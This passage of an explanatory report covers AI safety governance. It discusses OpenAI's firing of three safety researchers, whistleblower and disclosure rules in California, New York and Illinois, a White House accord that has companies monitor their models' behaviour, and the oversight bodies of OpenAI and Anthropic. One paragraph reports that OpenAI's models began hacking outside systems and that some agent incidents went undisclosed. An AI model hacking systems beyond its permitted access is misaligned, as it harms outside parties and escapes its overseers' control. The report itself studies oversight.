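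OpenAI's research leaders answered publicly on 9 October, in a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said an investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what’s outlined in the letter" and that the three were not dismissed for raising safety concerns. They also said OpenAI forgives good-faith mistakes, has never fired anyone for raising concerns and agrees that monitorability needs an industry-wide commitment. The company told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. According to the Associated Press (2026), it did not say what they had done.

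OpenAI has not disclosed what information the researchers mishandled, who received it or which rule they broke. It issued one statement for all three, so readers can't tell which accusation applies to whom or whether all three committed the further breach. It is unclear whether OpenAI has told the researchers what that breach was. METR should know what Korbak told it, but it declined to comment to NPR, about five weeks before it signed a new agreement with OpenAI.

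The later evidence fits either account. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. The November agreement suggests that it did not want a complete break, but doesn't explain why it fired Korbak. An employer with a strong case may keep quiet to protect its former staff's privacy or avoid a lawsuit, and one with a weak case also has good reason to do so. Mowshowitz accepts that OpenAI might have legal and ethical reasons for silence, but thinks its record justifies scepticism. He cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who says the company fired him on a pretext after he took security concerns to the board.

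Whichever account is true, a researcher at OpenAI who talks to outside evaluators now knows that three people lost their jobs in a dispute partly about such contacts, but not what they did wrong. OpenAI later set a clearer rule for Apollo Research's visit, that only authorised employees may discuss substantive matters with its assessors. This allows much less than the open dialogue the three had asked for.

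### What departing staff may say

The researchers could criticise OpenAI within days of leaving partly because it had dropped an earlier restriction. Until 2024, the company asked departing staff to sign non-disparagement agreements, promising not to criticise it. Former employees said that refusing could cost them millions of dollars' worth of shares they had already earned. Under those terms, a researcher whose project had lost its compute would have had to choose between saying so publicly and keeping the shares.

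OpenAI said it voided the provisions for all current and former employees in May 2024. In July, whistleblowers told the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, that OpenAI's severance, non-disclosure and employee agreements could illegally penalise workers who took concerns to federal regulators. Senator Chuck Grassley's staff had twice asked for records of the agreements without receiving them, and he then demanded proof of what had changed. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected the right to raise issues with any government agency, according to the Press Herald's *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it’s not silencing staff* (2024).

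According to NDTV, OpenAI said it would not enforce non-disparagement agreements unless they were mutual. A mutual agreement can be fair, since a departing employee may also want protection from criticism, but it can also buy the employee's silence. If Larkfield offered the researcher behind the dieting study six months' pay and a promise of good references, and she promised not to criticise Larkfield, the public would learn as little as if Larkfield had threatened her shares.

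Former employees released from a non-disparagement clause still have a duty of confidentiality. They can call a decision reckless, but they may be sued if they publish the memo that records it. Before his dismissal, Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and happy that he was allowed to say so. He and his colleagues could later describe their exit meetings, but readers can't compare their accounts with the company's internal records.

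### What the state laws protect and require

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), in force since January 2026, is the law most relevant to safety employees. It applies to developers of "frontier models", which take more than 10^26 computing operations to train. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025) explains this threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have additional duties.

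A developer may not use a contract or policy to stop covered employees from reporting certain dangers, or retaliate against them for doing so. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on an ordinary product team may not be covered. University researchers and outside evaluators are not covered, because the developer does not employ them. Employees must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's other rules. They may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem.

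If such an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway for legitimate reasons. This demanding standard matters because a company can nearly always name some rule that a researcher broke. Large developers must also offer an anonymous channel for reports, update the person who reported each month, and share reports and responses with officers and directors every quarter.

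OpenAI's dismissals show the limits of this protection. METR is neither a public authority nor a manager, so telling METR something is not in itself a protected report under SB 53. Korbak's warnings to his managers about monitorability might be protected if he reasonably believed the danger met the law's definition. A lawsuit would therefore depend on whether OpenAI fired him for his warnings or for how he handled information, which the two sides dispute. It could also give a court access to records that neither the public nor the researchers can see.

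The rest of SB 53 concerns what companies must disclose. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists a safety framework, a report before each new model's release, risk assessments sent to the state's emergency office, and reports of critical safety incidents. A company normally has 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. A large developer must follow its own framework. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. It may remove trade secrets and sensitive security details, but should describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can.

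Such rules could protect a funding promise if the company put it in its framework. OpenAI announced its 20% pledge in a blog post, before the law existed. If Larkfield promised its safety team 10% of all compute each quarter in its framework, giving the team 4% would break the law. Larkfield could still lower the figure, but it would have to publish the change and justify it. This gives companies a reason to leave such figures out, and the law does not require them to include any.

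The table assumes that Larkfield is a large frontier developer in California.

| What Larkfield does | What SB 53 provides |
|---|---|
| Closes a safety team | No notice, unless the closure materially changes its published framework |
| Cuts safety compute from 10% to 4% | No limit, unless the framework promised a figure |
| Falsely states that it follows its framework | A penalty of up to $1 million, which only the attorney general can seek |
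| Fires a safety researcher for warning the attorney general of a catastrophic danger | She can sue, and Larkfield must prove it would have fired her anyway |
| Fires her for giving the same warning to a newspaper | No protection under this law |
| Blocks the dieting study | Nothing, because the harm falls outside the law's definition of catastrophic risk |

The last row follows from the law's narrow definition of catastrophe, which is roughly a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A chatbot that gradually harms many teenagers would not meet it. A researcher who reported a study that found this harm would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation of law. She might have to identify a consumer protection rule that the chatbot had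 broken, which is harder than showing that the study found harm.

The maximum penalty is also small for the largest companies. At annual revenue of $40 billion, OpenAI takes in $1 million about every 13 minutes. The publicity of a state lawsuit, or the risk that a false statement would count against the company in a private case, is probably a stronger deterrent.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, much faster than California normally requires. They can be fined up to $1 million for a first violation. The act has no whistleblower section like California's, so staff in New York rely mainly on the state's general labour law.

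Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is similar to the other two and also takes effect at the start of 2027. Its main addition is an annual independent audit of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, which no other state requires. An auditor who returns every year could notice that a company has stopped work it described the year before. An audit will probably reveal more about research if the company's framework makes specific promises that the auditor can check.

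None of the three laws sets a minimum budget or share of compute for safety research. None requires a company to announce that it has closed a safety team, list the studies it stopped, or give reasons for ending an outside grant. Budget rules encourage companies to relabel other work as safety research, and disclosure rules can discourage studies. Reporting safety compute each year under a standard definition would avoid most of these problems.

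### The White House accord

Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Donald Trump on 29 September 2026, two days before the press reported OpenAI's dismissals. The heads of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

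Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) sets out four layers of control that the companies agreed to. They would monitor their models' capabilities and behaviour, give an internal team the power to check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess it as well, and have an independent board committee receive both sets of reports and see that the company fixes any problems. Only the internal team layer concerns staffing, and the companies did not agree how large the team should be or whether it should do research.

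Outside assessment is the most useful of the four promises, but the accord leaves its most important terms open. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that the accord sets no qualifications for auditors, no standards of independence or testing, and no requirement to publish the results. A company can therefore choose and pay its assessor, limit the assessor's questions and keep the report private while still complying with the accord's wording. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, described a similar gap as a question of who audits the auditors. Desai has a commercial interest in the answer, since the firm sells accredited AI assurance.

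Two California laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 will require AI auditors to register with the state and bar them from an audit if a financial or other interest could be expected to impair their objectivity. Auditors also can't assign anyone who was responsible for the same matter at the audited company within the previous 12 months. The laws don't require AI companies to be audited, although an audit can help reduce a company's legal liability, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Registration becomes compulsory in 2029, but Newsom has ordered the state to bring some deadlines forward by about a year. He has also raised the possibility of placing approved auditors inside AI companies.

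Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it directly. It has no penalties, supervising agency or certificate, and the signatories agreed only that it may make sense to turn its steps into law over time. Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which shares many of the accord's principles.

Such promises may be enforceable indirectly. After seven companies made similar promises at the White House in 2023, a law firm's article, *Those AI commitments from the tech companies aren’t just voluntary*, argued that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could hold them to those promises because it can act against false or misleading statements to consumers. State authorities have almost identical powers. The argument is stronger for a specific claim than for a general aspiration. If Larkfield advertised to schools that an independent auditor had approved its safeguards when none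 had examined them, the FTC would have a clear case. If Larkfield had merely agreed that companies should engage auditors and then delayed, it would be hard to identify a false statement or anyone who relied on it.

Enforcement also depends on the regulator's willingness to act. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has opened an investigation into several leading AI companies that should compel them to produce documents. But Trump praised the accord as "tremendous self-policing", and the FTC under him is unlikely to use the accord as grounds for a test case about safety budgets.

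The signatories promised to keep meeting to set standards, and could in theory agree on a minimum share of compute for safety. A joint minimum would reduce companies' fear of falling behind if they spend more on safety. But the law firm Crowell & Moring warns that even the planned meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. Without a law authorising a joint minimum, the companies' lawyers might advise against it.

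The accord may have helped bring about OpenAI's November evaluator pilots, but more than two weeks before the White House meeting, Sam Altman had already promised to admit outside evaluators.

### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

Company boards can intervene faster than courts or legislatures because directors can ask for documents and replace executives, but some employees doubt that they will. In a 2024 open letter, current and former OpenAI staff wrote that AI companies had strong financial incentives to avoid oversight, and that they did not believe "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would change this, NBC Los Angeles reported in *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*.

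OpenAI created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, shortly after the Superalignment team broke up. Altman sat on it with other directors and several senior staff, including Madry, who then led the Preparedness team. According to Webtekno's Turkish news report *OpenAI Yeni Güvenlik Takımını Duyurdu*, the committee reviewed OpenAI's safety processes and advised the full board, which made the decisions. As chief executive, Altman was therefore helping to oversee his own decisions, and he could reassign some of the other members. By July the company had moved Madry to another role. That summer, five senators asked about the company's public safety commitments, and Senator Schatz's office asked in a letter whether OpenAI would add independent experts to the committee.

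In September 2024 Sam Altman left OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, and the company made it an independent body of the board, chaired by Zico Kolter. The committee, along with the full board, gained the authority to delay a model's release until the company dealt with safety concerns. It now sits under the OpenAI Foundation's board.

This is a substantial power, but it applies to releases. OpenAI has published nothing to show that the committee can set a safety team's budget, approve a reorganisation or restore a cancelled study. It could influence these decisions indirectly by refusing to release a model until someone ran a test that managers had dropped. At Larkfield, such a committee could hold back the launch in schools until the safety team had tested long conversations. But it would need to know that the team had found a problem in them, and the managers who want to launch would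 usually write the briefing.

There is no public record of the committee delaying a release or objecting to a funding decision. Kolter declined in 2025 to say whether it had ever stopped or changed one, citing confidentiality, so outsiders cannot tell whether the committee has settled concerns privately or never raised any. In his September 2026 letter, Blumenthal asked about the committee and about why OpenAI had not disclosed some of its agents' incidents earlier. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a New York Times report from the same month that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. It is not publicly known whether those warnings reached the committee.

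Korbak, Balesni and Wang wrote to the committee only after they had lost their jobs, and OpenAI's research leaders gave the public answer. A stronger arrangement would let the committee review the dismissal of any senior safety researcher before it takes effect. That would also protect the company, because an independent finding that the three had seriously broken its rules would have been more convincing than the company's own.

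### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, as the company described it in 2023, has five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. They hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove some of the company's directors, and the number they could elect was due to grow over time to a majority of the board. The trustees choose their own successors, and Anthropic has to notify them before certain actions that could significantly change the company.

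The trust has used its main power, electing directors, to choose Jay Kreps, the head of a software company, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025. But trustees do not approve budgets, allocate compute or decide which studies go ahead, and there is no public record of the trust intervening in any of these. With a board majority, it could intervene indirectly by electing directors who would replace a chief executive who underfunded safety research. Trustees would probably keep such a drastic step for a crisis, so they might never act if a safety team lost only a few researchers each quarter.

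Anthropic's original design also let a sufficiently large majority of stockholders change the trust's terms without the trustees' consent. The company presented this as a safeguard in case the trust, an untested experiment, went wrong. That is reasonable, but it means the trust stays independent only as long as investors tolerate it. They would be most tempted to use the power if the trustees blocked something profitable.

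Both companies' directors need information that managers may not volunteer, and SB 53's quarterly reports give them some of it. If an Anthropic researcher used the anonymous channel to report that a cut had left a catastrophic danger unexamined, the law would require the company to share her report with the directors the trust had elected, even if her manager disagreed with it. The law would not require this for a complaint that the company had cut a useful study.
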